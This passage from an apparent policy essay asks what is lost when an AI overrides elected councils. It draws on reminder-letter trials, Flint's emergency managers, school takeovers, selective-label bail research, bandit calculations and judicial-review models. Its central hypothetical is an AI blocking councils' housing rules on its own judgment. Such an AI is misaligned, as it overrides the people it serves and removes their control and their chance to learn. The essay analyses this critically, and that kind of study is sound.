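Officials can also learn without waiting for voters to complain. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a national association of Brazilian municipalities at its convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. They randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors who attended and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters reminding people to pay their taxes. A presenter went through the results of several trials, including one from Peru in which a simple letter had raised the share of people who paid by 10%.

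Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers telephoned the municipalities and asked what they were doing. In the group that received no invitation, 32% used some kind of reminder. Attending the session raised this by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to about 20 points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so an invitation changed policy in roughly four municipalities out of a hundred.

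Mayors in their last permitted term were as likely to attend the session as mayors who could run again, and apparently about as likely to adopt the letters. The last-term mayors must have had some motive other than re-election for wanting taxes collected. So feedback may do some good even where accountability is weak, although the comparison is imprecise because few of the mayors were in their last term.

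Reminder letters are also about the easiest reform to adopt, because they cost little and offend hardly anyone. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may have adopted the letters because they had just heard of them, regardless of what the trials found. In a second experiment, with 764 municipal officials, about a quarter did not change their estimate of a policy's effect at all after seeing a study of it. The rest paid too little attention to sample size. One study's sample was about eleven times as large as another's, but officials gave it less than twice the weight.

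Mayors in Brazil learned about reminder letters from what other governments had tried, without first having to see what happened when they sent none. This gives some support to a defender of the AI. If evidence from elsewhere works this well, a council may lose little when the AI blocks one of its rules. But some government had to try the letters first, and the mayors received the results as advice they could ignore.

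Cities don't always adopt changes they have tested themselves. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with the Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy that started as a British government unit. Most of the trials tested small changes to the wording or design of messages to residents. Years later, the cities were using the version they had tested in only 27% of cases.

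After finding out what worked, the cities mostly went back to what they had been doing. The strength of the results did little to predict which changes they kept. Whether a city already sent the message before the trial mattered much more. Cities adopted the new wording 67% of the time when staff only had to swap it into an existing message, but 12% of the time when the message was new and somebody had to keep sending it after the researchers left.

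These rates greatly affect the argument. The made-up calculation for the housing rule, in which the override avoided 40 evictions at first and caused 60 later, assumed that the council would have used the lesson. If the chance of that was only 27%, the override would be expected to cause about 16 later evictions, for a net reduction of 24. At 67%, it would be expected to cause about 40, offsetting the 40 avoided at first.

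We can't assume that the rate for redesigned letters also holds for housing policy. Nobody loses their home because a parking reminder is badly worded, and no opposition councillor will campaign about it. When a failure hurts people who can complain publicly, a council has more reason to act than a city office has to keep sending a slightly better letter. But anyone who argues that overriding officials deprives a society of its ability to learn should say how often the society would have used what it learned.

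### Flint's emergency managers

The closest real cases to an AI overruling a council are those in which a state government took power from elected officials and gave it to managers it considered more competent. This goes further than blocking a single rule, because the manager takes over the whole job.

A Michigan law lets the governor appoint an emergency manager for a city that is running out of money. The manager exercises the powers of the mayor and council and answers to the state. Voters rejected an earlier version of the law in a referendum in November 2012. The next month, the legislature passed a replacement that included some spending, which protected it from another referendum under the state constitution.

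Flint, a poor and mostly Black city of about 100,000 people, had four emergency managers between December 2011 and April 2015. It had bought its water from Detroit for decades. In March 2013 the city council voted 7 to 1 to join a new regional pipeline, which would take about three years to build, and the emergency manager and the state treasurer approved the plan. The vote did not cover where Flint would get its water in the meantime. The Flint Water Advisory Task Force, a panel that the governor appointed to investigate, concluded in March 2016 that emergency managers, not elected officials, decided to use the Flint River, which was cheaper.

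Flint switched water sources on 25 April 2014. Michigan's Department of Environmental Quality had misread a federal rule and told the city it did not have to treat the water to prevent pipe corrosion. Lead from old pipes began to dissolve into the water.

Residents complained almost at once about the colour, the smell and rashes. The city found bacteria in the water that summer and told people to boil it. In October 2014 General Motors stopped using river water at its engine plant because it was rusting the parts. That month two of the governor's legal advisers suggested going back to Detroit's water, but the manager, Darnell Earley, objected to the cost. By January 2015 residents were bringing bottles of brown water to public meetings. On 23 March the council voted 7 to 1 to return to Detroit's water. Earley's successor, Gerald Ambrose, called the vote incomprehensible, said the change would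 cost more than $12 million a year, and kept the city on river water.

The managers knew about all of this and could have reversed the switch, so Flint had feedback, but the managers were not accountable to the residents. The residents could vote out the council, which agreed with them and had no power, but they could not vote out Ambrose. His job was to balance the budget, and the state department kept assuring everyone that the water met federal standards.

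The Task Force put most of the blame on that department. It also criticised the emergency manager law for removing the checks that exist when accountable officials make decisions in public. Ambrose left in April 2015, but the council did not get this decision back, because the terms of a state loan he had arranged prevented the city from returning to Detroit's water without the state's permission.

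People outside the government forced the change. Researchers from Virginia Tech, working with residents, found high lead levels in tap water that summer. In September Mona Hanna-Attisha, a Flint paediatrician, used hospital records to show that the share of young children with too much lead in their blood had risen from 2.4% to 4.9%. Flint went back to Detroit's water on 16 October 2015. A few weeks later its voters removed the mayor, Dayne Walling, who had publicly supported the original switch but had lacked the power to make it.

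Flint is weak evidence about an AI that makes the right decision in each case, though it is often cited as proof of what happens when experts overrule voters. The managers were wrong about the water, so most of the harm came from a bad decision rather than from anything people failed to learn. They were chosen for their skill with budgets and had little expertise in water. The city was also close to insolvency before they arrived. An elected council with the same debts might have chosen the river too, and the state department would have given it the same bad advice about corrosion.

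The vote of March 2015 is more informative, because it shows what the council would have done when the manager did the opposite. If the council could have found the money, it would have stopped using the river almost seven months earlier. The councillors did not need to understand the problem to vote this way. Lead was not yet a public issue, and they were responding to people who said the water looked and smelled wrong. Dewey's account of democracy depends on this kind of correction.

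### State takeovers of school districts

A single disaster may not be typical. US states have also been taking over school districts since the late 1980s, usually because of low test scores or money trouble, and there are enough of these cases to compare. The state typically appoints someone to run the schools and either abolishes the elected school board or makes it advisory.

Schueler and Bleiberg (2022), in *Evaluating Education Governance*, studied 35 school districts that states took over between 2011 and 2016. They compared the change in each district's test scores after the takeover with the change in districts that kept local control. On average, takeovers did not raise scores, and they seem to have lowered English scores during the first few years.

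Results varied a good deal around that average. In other work, Schueler, Joshua Goodman and David Deming studied Lawrence, Massachusetts, whose schools the state took over in 2011, and found large gains in math and small gains in reading within two years. So some of these managers did better than the boards they replaced, at least as measured by tests.

Such comparisons are often difficult because a declining district might have kept declining without a takeover, or recovered by itself after an unusually bad year. Looking at several years of scores before each takeover reduces this problem but does not remove it. The way states chose districts also complicates the comparison. Schueler and Bleiberg found that low scores explained takeovers less well in districts where more of the students were Black. Some of these districts may have lost their boards for reasons that had little to do with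 how well they taught.

Domingo Morel's *Takeover* (2018) examines the political effects of state takeovers of school districts. School boards have often been the first elected offices that Black residents of American cities won, and Morel finds that takeovers tended to reduce Black communities' representation. But in Newark, New Jersey, where the state took over the schools in 1995, Latino residents had held little power under the old board and at first gained some under the state. An existing democracy may underrepresent some of the people it governs, and an outside authority can occasionally give them more power. The section "What citizens lose when their decisions stop counting" discusses whether people lose the habit of taking part when their votes stop counting.

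Newark's voters went on electing a school board for most of the two decades that followed, but it could only advise. When a state-appointed superintendent announced a plan in 2013 to reorganise the city's schools, many parents and students protested, but the board could not stop the plan. Ras Baraka, a high-school principal, ran for mayor the next year largely on his opposition to it, and won. The mayor had no authority over the schools either, but the state could not easily ignore the result. The superintendent left in 2015, and the state returned control of the schools to the city in 2018. Voters had used the mayoral election to object, though this took longer than voting out a school board would have. They could do this because the state had taken over only the schools, whereas in Flint the manager also held the mayor's powers.

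Takeovers did not raise test scores on average, so most of them do not resemble an AI with the better answer either. Lawrence comes closest. Testing the argument there would require seeing whether local people, once they were running the schools again, chose better or worse than they would have if the state had never taken over. Test scores from the years of state control don't show this.

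## What nobody learns when a decision is blocked

Flint's residents could tell that something was wrong with the river water because the managers' decision had gone ahead and brown water was coming out of the taps. When an AI blocks a decision, nobody sees what the results would have been. In the housing-benefit example, landlords still get the rent as usual after April, and by the end of the year the city can count evictions only under the old rule. If there were 200, the AI's forecast implies that there would have been 240 under the new rule. A councillor who voted for the change may believe there would have been 150, and the city has no count under the new rule to test either figure against.

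Feedback is one-sided because people see the results of actions that went ahead but never of those that somebody blocked. This makes the AI's record look better than it is. An AI might review 100 council rules, allowing 80 and blocking 20. If eight of the allowed rules go badly and eight of the blocked ones would have gone well, the AI has made sixteen mistakes, but people can find only the first eight. The people who maintain it will mostly hear complaints about rules it allowed, so their corrections may well make it stricter.

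### Jailed defendants and untasted apples

Researchers have studied this problem closely in American bail decisions. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, partly by predicting whether he will return to court. The court finds out if she releases him, but if she jails him, nobody learns whether he would have returned. In a 2017 paper, Lakkaraju and colleagues called this *The Selective Labels Problem*, where a "label" is the outcome a program learns to predict. The problem complicated the work of Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They wanted to know whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than judges, but they had crime records only for the defendants judges had released. The problem extends well beyond criminal justice, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*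 (2025) points out. For instance, a bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it lends to her.

The gap matters more because judges don't jail people at random. They see things in the courtroom that aren't recorded in the file. If two men have the same age, charge and record, an algorithm can't tell them apart, but the judge may have jailed one of them because of how he behaved in court. The released man's conduct is then a poor guide to what the jailed man would have done if released.

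Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with identical files and releases 80, eight of whom miss their hearing. If the judge had released all 100, the share who missed their hearing could have been anywhere from 8%, if the other 20 had all appeared, to 28%, if none of them had. The records alone cannot narrow that range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers from such data only under two assumptions. Among people with the same file, the decision to release must be unrelated to how they would behave, and every kind of defendant must have some chance of release. When judges act on information missing from the file, the data give only a partial answer.

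Differences between judges help researchers make up for the missing outcomes. Courts often assign cases almost at random, so a strict judge and a lenient one see similar defendants. Suppose the strict judge releases 60 out of 100 and the lenient judge releases 80. Researchers know how the lenient judge's 80 behaved after release, so they can have the algorithm pick 20 of them it would have jailed and check whether the other 60 behaved better than the strict judge's 60. Lakkaraju and colleagues compared algorithms with judges in this way. The method cannot test the algorithm on defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) also used the near-random assignment of judges, in New York City, to correct an algorithm for the missing outcomes, which made its predictions more accurate.

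These methods need decision-makers who disagree. Consistency is normally a virtue in an official, since it means that similar people get similar treatment, but a single AI that applies one standard to every council leaves researchers without a lenient decision-maker to learn from. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) deals with the related problem of cases that are never approved, such as those of defendants whom the law makes ineligible for bail. It proposes that if experts consistently reject a certain kind of case, the algorithm can assume that those cases would have gone badly. This is reasonable if the experts know their job. But if an AI reviewed the decisions of a whole country, the method would assume that the AI's consistent rejections were right, which is what people want to check.

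All of this concerns existing records. Someone still making decisions can also let some doubtful cases through to see what happens, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long model this situation mathematically in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. A learner sees apples one at a time, accepts or rejects each by its appearance, and finds out whether it was good only if she accepts it.

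In *Apple Tasting* (2023), a learner succeeds if her average number of mistakes per apple, beyond those the best rule in some fixed set would have made, shrinks to zero as the number of apples grows. This is often possible with one-sided feedback, where she hears only about the apples she accepts, but she may make many more mistakes than with full feedback. In some problems where a perfect rule exists, a learner who hears the truth about every apple makes only a limited number of mistakes, however many apples arrive. With one-sided feedback, her total mistakes grow roughly with the square root of the number of apples. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) treats her position as a trade-off, since biting into a doubtful apple may be unpleasant but tells her something she can use later.

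The learner in these models chooses which apples to taste, but councillors whose decisions an AI can override have to learn from whichever decisions it allows.

### Why the better-looking option can stay wrong

A small calculation shows how an AI can be right to block a policy every time and still leave people worse off than if it had let them try it. Imagine that a council has two ways of helping households that are behind with their rent. It counts a case as a success if the household is still in its home a year later. Policy A, a repayment plan, has run for years and succeeds 60% of the time. Policy B, under which a caseworker negotiates with the landlord, is new. On the available evidence, B has a 30% chance of being very good, with a success rate of 90%, and a 70% chance of being poor, with a success rate of 30%. Its expected success rate is

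0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48.

The councillors want to use B. The AI blocks it because the estimate for B is 48% and the estimate for A is 60%, and it is right to do so. Nobody learns anything about B by watching A at work, so the estimate for B stays at 48% indefinitely, and the AI is right to block B for every later household too.

Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler has to find out which of several machines pays best while losing money on the others. A gambler who follows the "greedy" rule always plays the machine that currently looks best, and can settle on the wrong one for good. Here there is a 70% chance that blocking B does no harm and a 30% chance that it deprives the council of three successes in every ten cases for as long as A continues.

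Now suppose the council tries B with ten households. On average, 10 × (0.60 − 0.48) = 1.2 fewer of them will keep their homes than under A. The council will adopt B if at least seven of the ten keep their homes. That happens 98.7% of the time if B is good and 1.1% of the time if it is poor, so the council chooses the better policy about 99% of the time in either case.

If we assume for simplicity that the pilot always identifies the better option, there is a 30% chance that the council switches to B and gains 0.3 successes in each later case. Otherwise it keeps A and gains nothing. The average gain is therefore 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09 successes per later case, which makes up for the pilot's expected loss of 1.2 successes after about 14 more cases. Over 1,000 cases, including the ten in the pilot, the expected net gain is 990 × 0.09 − 1.2, or about 88 successes. Allowing for the few times when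 the pilot misleads the council lowers this to about 85.

These figures depend heavily on how uncertain the AI was. If B had only a 10% chance of being good, it would take 80 later cases for the pilot's benefits to outweigh its expected harm. At 1% it would take 980, even if the pilot's results were never misleading. So little knowledge is lost when an AI blocks a policy it has strong grounds to think is bad, but the loss can be large when it blocks one that looks only slightly worse on thin evidence. Both blocks are the right choice for the case at hand, so we can't tell how much knowledge is lost through an AI's overrides just from knowing that it always picks the better option.

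The calculation also assumes a long series of similar cases, but a rule that changes how a whole city pays its rents may come up only once in ten years. It assumes, too, that the council acts on what it finds. If the council took up a successful B only 27% of the time, which is how often DellaVigna, Kim and Linos found US cities using the changes they had tested, the gain would fall from 88 to about 23. The 1.2 lost successes are also real households, which would lose out so that the council could learn something. Still, 1.2 is far fewer than 40, which is one reason to set aside a few cases for pilots, as "Ways to intervene that keep feedback alive" discusses. An AI that looked further ahead might run the pilot itself, a reply considered in "Would a far-sighted AI avoid these costs?"

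### Forecasts that come true because people act on them

Sometimes a block has visible results that seem to prove the AI right, even though it may have been wrong. An AI might forecast that a run-down estate will be half empty in ten years and block the council's repair plan as a waste of money. Ten years later the estate is half empty. The AI predicted this, but we would expect the same result if the repairs would have saved the estate.

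*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to dying cancer patients because of the side-effects. It decides to reserve the treatment for those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so patients who have them no longer get radiotherapy. But these tumours also respond better to it, so the hospital now gives radiotherapy to patients who don't benefit and withholds it from those who would.

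Some invented numbers show why the hospital might not notice. There are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When everyone got radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group were alive after six months. Under the new policy the figures are 60 and 20, so 20 more people have died. A common test of such a model is how often it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The model's score on this test rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' chances of survival are now further apart, which makes survivors easier to distinguish from patients who died.

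The proofs by van Amsterdam and colleagues cover a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and the hospital previously treated either everybody or nobody. Their simulations of that setting produced harmful models that kept or improved their scores without any extreme assumptions about the treatment. A helpful model's score can also fall. If doctors give cholesterol drugs to patients the model flags as at high risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, fewer of those patients have heart attacks and the model's score may drop. A hospital that judged the model by its score might then abandon it even though it was saving lives.

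Checking whether the predicted percentages come true can't show whether a model helps or harms patients. In the radiotherapy example, the check would reveal a change, because the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast tumours will survive and only 20% now do. But a model that saves lives also makes its percentages wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, if the percentages are right both before and after doctors start using the model, then the model either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference.

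The radiotherapy model was never right case by case, because it predicted how long patients would live when the hospital needed to know how much the treatment would help them. But it shows how people could also go on trusting an AI whose decisions were good at the start and later became bad. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* imagines a hospital that uses a model to decide who may go on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital turns away patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, who might include people who have had stem-cell transplants. If ECMO later improves enough to save these patients, nobody will notice, because none of them is ever connected to it. Similarly, the forecast of 40 evictions could be correct this year and out of date in five, once most tenants pay their rent automatically from bank accounts, and the city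 would have no new results from which to learn this.

Doctors who treat cardiac arrest have worried about this problem for years, because most patients who die in intensive care after an arrest die after doctors withdraw life support, expecting a poor outcome. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations* examined 2,391 people in a coma after resuscitation, of whom 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew treatment. A panel of 38 experts reviewed those deaths and believed that 913 patients, or 64%, had had some chance of recovery. That chance may often have been small, so 913 people would not necessarily have recovered. The experts may also have been too hopeful, and nobody can check because the treatment stopped.

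### Letting people see their own ideas fail

In the cases discussed so far, both the AI and the council would have learned something from the missing results. But an AI might have so much evidence from other cities that it has nothing left to learn from this one. Even then, a model by the political scientist Alexander Hirsch suggests that letting the council go ahead could be worthwhile.

In *Experimentation and Persuasion in Political Organizations*, Hirsch (2016) considers a superior and a subordinate who want the same thing but disagree about how to get it. The superior can impose her policy, but the subordinate has to carry it out, and he works less hard on a policy he doesn't believe in. Hirsch shows that she is often better off deferring to him. He then puts in more effort, and the results are more informative because he can't blame a failure on half-hearted work. Sometimes she should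 let him try his policy even when she is certain it is wrong, because its failure will persuade him that he was mistaken.

In an invented example, the superior's policy produces 8 units of benefit a year if the subordinate works hard at it and 4 if he doesn't. His own policy produces nothing. If she imposes hers for three years, she gets 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. If she lets him try his own in the first year, and its failure fully convinces him to work hard at hers, she gets 0 + 8 + 8 = 16. Over two years, both approaches would produce 8, so letting him fail is better only if they will work together for longer than that.

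In the bandit example, trying B is worthwhile because nobody knows how good it is, but in Hirsch's model a trial is worthwhile even if the superior already knows the answer, because the subordinate doesn't. If an AI blocks the council's housing rule, the councillors may keep believing in it. They may put little effort into the old system, vote for similar rules elsewhere, and tell voters that a machine stopped them from helping tenants. Seeing the evictions for themselves might have changed their minds about much more than this one rule.

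The model is a theory of organisations, where a superior who lets a subordinate fail shares the goal that suffers. But when an AI lets a city council fail so that councillors learn, tenants lose their homes. Hirsch also doubts that such lessons always work. In *Why political disagreements over how the world works may be easier*, a 2016 article for a general audience, he mentions speculation that John Boehner, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, let Tea Party Republicans shut down the government to show them it was futile. By 2016 Boehner had lost his job and the Tea Party was stronger. Hirsch suggests that the two sides may have had different goals, or that the strategy failed.

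### Whether other evidence can fill the gap

A defender of the AI can correctly reply that a city can often learn about a bad rule from trials elsewhere, simulations or old records instead of trying it. The Brazilian mayors in the previous section, for example, adopted reminder letters partly because of a trial in Peru.

Evidence from elsewhere is most useful when it comes from a place that did what this one is not allowed to do. For example, doctors in some countries and communities do not withdraw life support after cardiac arrest, for cultural, legal or religious reasons. *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest* notes that studies there run less risk of self-fulfilling predictions. If patients with a certain test result never wake up even where doctors always continue treatment, doctors elsewhere have a much better reason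 to trust the test. They still have to ask whether their own patients are similar and receive the same care.

The housing rule is harder to transfer. How many tenants fall behind depends on how soon local landlords go to court, how high rents are compared with wages, and whether the city has a decent debt-advice service. An AI could adjust for the differences that other cities recorded, but landlords' attitudes to tenants who pay them directly probably aren't recorded anywhere. And if one AI reviews every city's rules by the same standard and blocks this one everywhere, no other city will have tried it, however similar its conditions.

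Old records can replace a trial if officials treated similar people differently for reasons the records contain, but not if nobody of the relevant kind ever got the new treatment. A city may already pay a few tenants directly because they asked for it, but people who ask to manage their own rent are probably better at it than those who don't, so their results may not hold for other tenants.

A simulation can show what follows from what its builders already know, which can be a great deal. It could show how a two-week delay in payments would affect tenants with no savings. But if nobody knows whether landlords would start doing repairs once tenants held the money, the builders have to assume an answer, and the simulation's results will only reflect that assumption. A very capable AI might make much better assumptions than people can, but someone would still need results from real tenants to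 confirm them.

Even excellent evidence from elsewhere might not persuade the people who need to be convinced. Hirsch thinks that research rarely changes anyone's mind in a political argument, and that trying things out works better. The mayors who adopted the letters are evidence against his view, but they hadn't been strongly committed to sending no letters. Councillors who had campaigned on paying tenants directly would be harder to persuade.

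In some areas of policy, an override prevents little learning because trials would teach little anyway. Hirsch's examples are wars, where the stakes are too high; the protection of civil rights, where results are hard to measure; and financial crises, which move too fast. He expects trials to be more useful in areas such as crime, pollution and schools, and housing benefit is surely closer to these.

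Trials are also much better at settling disagreements about what works than disagreements about what to aim for. Some councillors might accept the forecast of 40 evictions and still want tenants to control their own money. Results from another city would not show that they were wrong. Hirsch also warns that people who oppose a policy's aims have a reason to sabotage any trial of it. If Fuerstein is right that people sometimes learn what they want by living under a policy, those councillors or their opponents might still change their minds, but only through their own city's experience.

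## What officials do when they expect to be overruled

Councillors who know that an AI will check their rules may write them differently. They might do less research, since the AI will do it anyway, or promise things that they expect the AI to stop. But they might take more care, because an override is public and embarrassing. Most of the theory about these responses comes from economics and the study of courts, while the best observations come from sport.

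### Doing less homework

Suppose a housing officer can spend the winter finding out how direct payments would affect tenants. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modeled this kind of situation in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). A subordinate investigates a question, knowing that her superior may also find the answer and, if so, will decide without her. In the full model the superior also chooses how hard to look, but only the subordinate's choice is needed here.

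Let *e* be the probability that the officer finds the answer. Finding it more reliably takes more work, which costs her *e*²/2. Let *b* be what she gains if the city acts on her answer, and *E* the probability that the AI has an answer already, in which case nobody uses hers. On average she gets

(1 − *E*) · *e* · *b* − *e*²/2,

which is largest when *e* = (1 − *E*) · *b*. The likelier the AI is to know, the less she investigates. With *b* = 0.8, the results are:

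| Chance that the AI has the answer | Chance that the officer finds it | Chance that at least one of them has it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 37.5% | 50% | 69% |
| 50% | 40% | 70% |
| 75% | 20% | 80% |
| 95% | 4% | 95% |

An AI that has the answer half the time leaves the city worse informed than if the officer had worked alone, because she cuts back by more than the AI contributes. The city gains only if the AI has the answer more than 75% of the time. (If *b* were below 0.5, she would never have worked very hard, and any AI would improve matters.)

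So the model gives the least reason to object to the kind of AI at issue here, one that nearly always has the better answer. The harm comes when the AI is unexpectedly unavailable. If it fails in a week when the council has to decide something, there is a 4% chance that the officer knows the answer, compared with 80% before. She would resume her research if she knew in advance that the AI could not help with a question, so the decisions that suffer are those where nobody expected to need her, and any others that her research would have informed as a by-product.

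Aghion and Tirole noted that a superior with many subordinates is too busy to look into everything, which gives the subordinates a reason to find things out for themselves. They would have much less reason to do so under an AI that reads every file.

Much of this loss would occur even if the AI only advised. An officer who expects good advice, and expects the council to take it, has just as little reason to spend the winter on research. An argument against overrides in particular has to show what further loss they cause. An officer whose council can reject the forecast may still want to be able to argue with it, but under an override, arguing can't change the outcome.

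Officials also work for reasons the model leaves out. Flint's councillors kept responding to complaints about the water and voted to change it, even though the emergency manager could ignore the vote.

### Bold proposals and a reviewer who can stop them

Legal scholars have long worried about a similar problem with courts. *Judicial Review and Democratic Failure* (Fox and Stephenson, 2010) traces this worry to James Bradley Thayer, who wrote in 1893 that judges should strike down a law only if no reasonable person could think it constitutional. Later critics developed his concern that legislators will stop asking whether a law is sound if they can rely on the courts to do so. *Judicial Review as a Response to Political Posturing* (Fox and Stephenson, 2011) works out when this would happen.

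In their model, a leader chooses between an ordinary policy and a bold one. Suppose the ordinary policy is right 80% of the time. Able leaders can tell which policy is right. Less able leaders know only the odds, so they would serve voters best by always choosing the ordinary policy. Voters want to keep able leaders, but they must vote before they learn how the policy worked.

Suppose also that one leader in five is able. If less able leaders always chose the ordinary policy, voters who saw a bold policy would know that the leader was able, and voters who saw an ordinary one would put the chance at about 17%. So less able leaders have a reason to choose the bold policy without grounds for it, which Fox and Stephenson call posturing. Leaders in the model want both the right policy and another term, and how often a less able leader postures depends on how much he cares about each. If he cares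 only about re-election, he proposes the bold policy 20% of the time, as often as an able leader does, and voters learn nothing about his ability from his choice.

The example changes if there is also a judge who wants the right policy, does not face election, and can block a bold policy before it takes effect. Her reading of the evidence is right 60% of the time. Without her, a less able leader who proposes the bold policy has a 20% chance of ending up with the right one, against 80% if he had stayed with the ordinary one. If she blocks or allows proposals according to her reading, his chance rises to 60%. Posturing then lowers his chance of ending up with the right policy by 20 percentage points instead of 60, and this reduction in the harm is called the bailout effect.

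Voters also learn about a leader's ability from the judge's ruling. Less able leaders' bold proposals are more often wrong, so she blocks them more often, and voters think less of a leader whose policy she has blocked. Fox and Stephenson call this the legitimation effect, and it usually makes posturing less attractive.

Which effect is stronger depends largely on what leaders want. The bailout matters most to those who care about policy, because the harm a bad policy would do had held them back. Leaders who care almost entirely about re-election respond mainly to the risk of a public rebuff. For them, review reduces posturing and improves policy under two conditions. First, each further gain in reputation must win no more votes than the last. Second, able leaders must be neither so common that the judge allows everything nor so rare that she blocks everything. With this judge, the second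 condition holds if between 25% and 50% of leaders are able.

Some leaders care so much about policy that they would never posture if there were no judge. Review cannot improve their decisions and may make them worse. If able leaders are rare, the judge may block every bold policy, including the good ones that able leaders propose. Less able leaders can then propose bold policies without harming policy, so they do it more often, which gives the judge good reason to keep blocking every one. If she ruled only after the election, she would still stop bad policies, but her ruling would come too late to warn voters, so review would increase posturing.

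In one of the paper's numerical examples, the judge closely resembles an AI that is right case by case. One leader in five is able, and leaders care nine times as much about re-election as about policy. Without the judge, less able leaders posture about 14.5% of the time, and the policy is right 77% of the time. With her, they posture 20% of the time, she blocks every bold proposal, and the policy is right 80% of the time. Each block is justified on the evidence, because even when her own reading favours the bold policy, there is a 54% chance that the ordinary one is better. But able and less able leaders now behave identically and get the same answer from her, so voters can no longer tell them apart.

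Voters lose little information in this example because they would have learned little even without the judge. A bold policy would have raised their estimate of the chance that the leader was able from 20% to 26%, and an ordinary one would have lowered it to 19%. The model does not cover later terms, so it does not show whether losing this much information would eventually harm voters more than three extra right decisions in every hundred would help them.

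A more accurate judge can even leave voters slightly worse off. In another example from the paper, half of all leaders are able. A judge who is hardly more accurate than a coin toss always defers to them, while one who is right 70% of the time blocks some policies. Less able leaders then posture 15% of the time instead of 12%, and the share of right policies falls from 86.4% to 86.3%. The judge wants the same thing as the voters, so she too would be better off if she could promise never to intervene.

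The judge in these examples is much less well informed than the AI in the housing case, and her own evidence is never strong enough to justify a bold policy by itself. Suppose instead that a reviewer was right 90% of the time and looked only at bold proposals. A less able leader would then do better to propose the bold policy just to have it checked (90%) than to stay with the ordinary one (80%). Fox and Stephenson recognise this possibility, and show that review can still leave voters with worse policies when the reviewer's evidence is this strong.

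But an accurate reviewer would also make overrides more informative. A reviewer that never made a mistake would never block an able leader, so a single block would identify a less able one. Voters might then judge their councillors better than by waiting to see what a rule did. This weakens the claim that voters cannot judge officials on a rule that never took effect.

Much depends on whether voters hear about the override and believe the AI was right. Voters in Pernambuco did not react to flyers saying auditors had rejected their mayor's accounts. Fox and Stephenson found little evidence on how court rulings change what people think of the officials who made a policy. Councillors can also blame the AI for the override and take credit for a popular rule whose results nobody will see. Some scholars of courts believe politicians are occasionally relieved when judges strike down a measure that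 the politicians had felt obliged to propose.

Voters can also blame the wrong person, as Flint's arguably did when they removed their mayor over the water.

### Letting the policy run first

The AI in the housing example blocks the rule before April. Ward and Gabel extend the model in *Judicial Review Timing and Legislative Posturing* to examine what changes if the reviewer steps in later. In their version, a policy lasts for two periods, followed by an election. They compare a court that rules before the first period with one that rules between the two periods and can therefore undo only half of a bad policy.

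A less able leader who postures then has to endure the bad policy for at least one period, so the bailout is worth less to him. Ward and Gabel prove that, for any given approach by the judge, such a leader never postures more under the later court and may posture less. When he postures less, voters can more easily tell able leaders from the rest.

This gives voters one period of bad policy. If leaders mostly want re-election, they posture a good deal under either court, and voters are better off with the court that rules first. If leaders care enough about policy, the later court is never worse for voters and is sometimes better. Ward and Gabel suggest that the later court suits a well-staffed legislature whose members face term limits. They note that ruling first was generally better in an earlier model by Dragu, Fan and Kuklinski, and they suspect the results differ partly because the politicians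 in their own model care about policy as well as votes.

This gives the city a reason to let some rules run, apart from the evidence they would produce. Voters in the model never see a policy's results before they vote, so the whole benefit comes from leaders being more careful. Anything the council learned from a few months of real arrears would add to that benefit, but the rule might also run long enough to cause evictions.

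### Tennis umpires under review

Nobody has yet observed a council under an AI that can overrule it. In 2006, however, professional tennis tournaments began to let players challenge line calls. When a player did, Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed, upheld or reversed the umpire's call in front of the crowd. Hawk-Eye had already recorded matches at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so researchers can check umpires' original calls with and without review. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues did this for 698 men's matches, 109 of which had no review, in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2026).

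Umpires became more likely to call close balls in. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, on balls that landed up to 20 mm out, and fell by 4.1 points on balls that landed up to 20 mm in.

Umpires seem to have moved towards wrongly calling balls in, probably because that mistake was less unpleasant to have corrected. When an umpire wrongly calls a ball in, the correction usually settles the point. A wrong "out" call stops a rally that should have continued, so the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and a player may well dispute that decision too. After a reversal, umpires' later close calls in the same match also moved away from the mistake they had just made, and there is some evidence that they moved further when the mistake was a wrong "out" call.

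Neither of the two main figures is very precise. If umpires had not changed, a difference as large as the 8.6-point rise would appear about 5% of the time, and one as large as the 4.1-point fall about 26% of the time. The contrast between the two sides of the line is better supported. Almog and colleagues estimate it at 14.5 points, using a slightly wider band of balls that landed in. But tournaments did not adopt review at random, and when the comparison is limited to events that the data cover both with and without review, the contrast falls to 10.2 points and is no longer statistically significant.

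Umpires showed no clear sign of relaxing because the cameras would catch their errors. Within 100 mm of the line, their original calls were wrong 1.1 percentage points less often under review, a difference that could easily be chance. But on serves within 20 mm of the line, which are fast and hard to see, their error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

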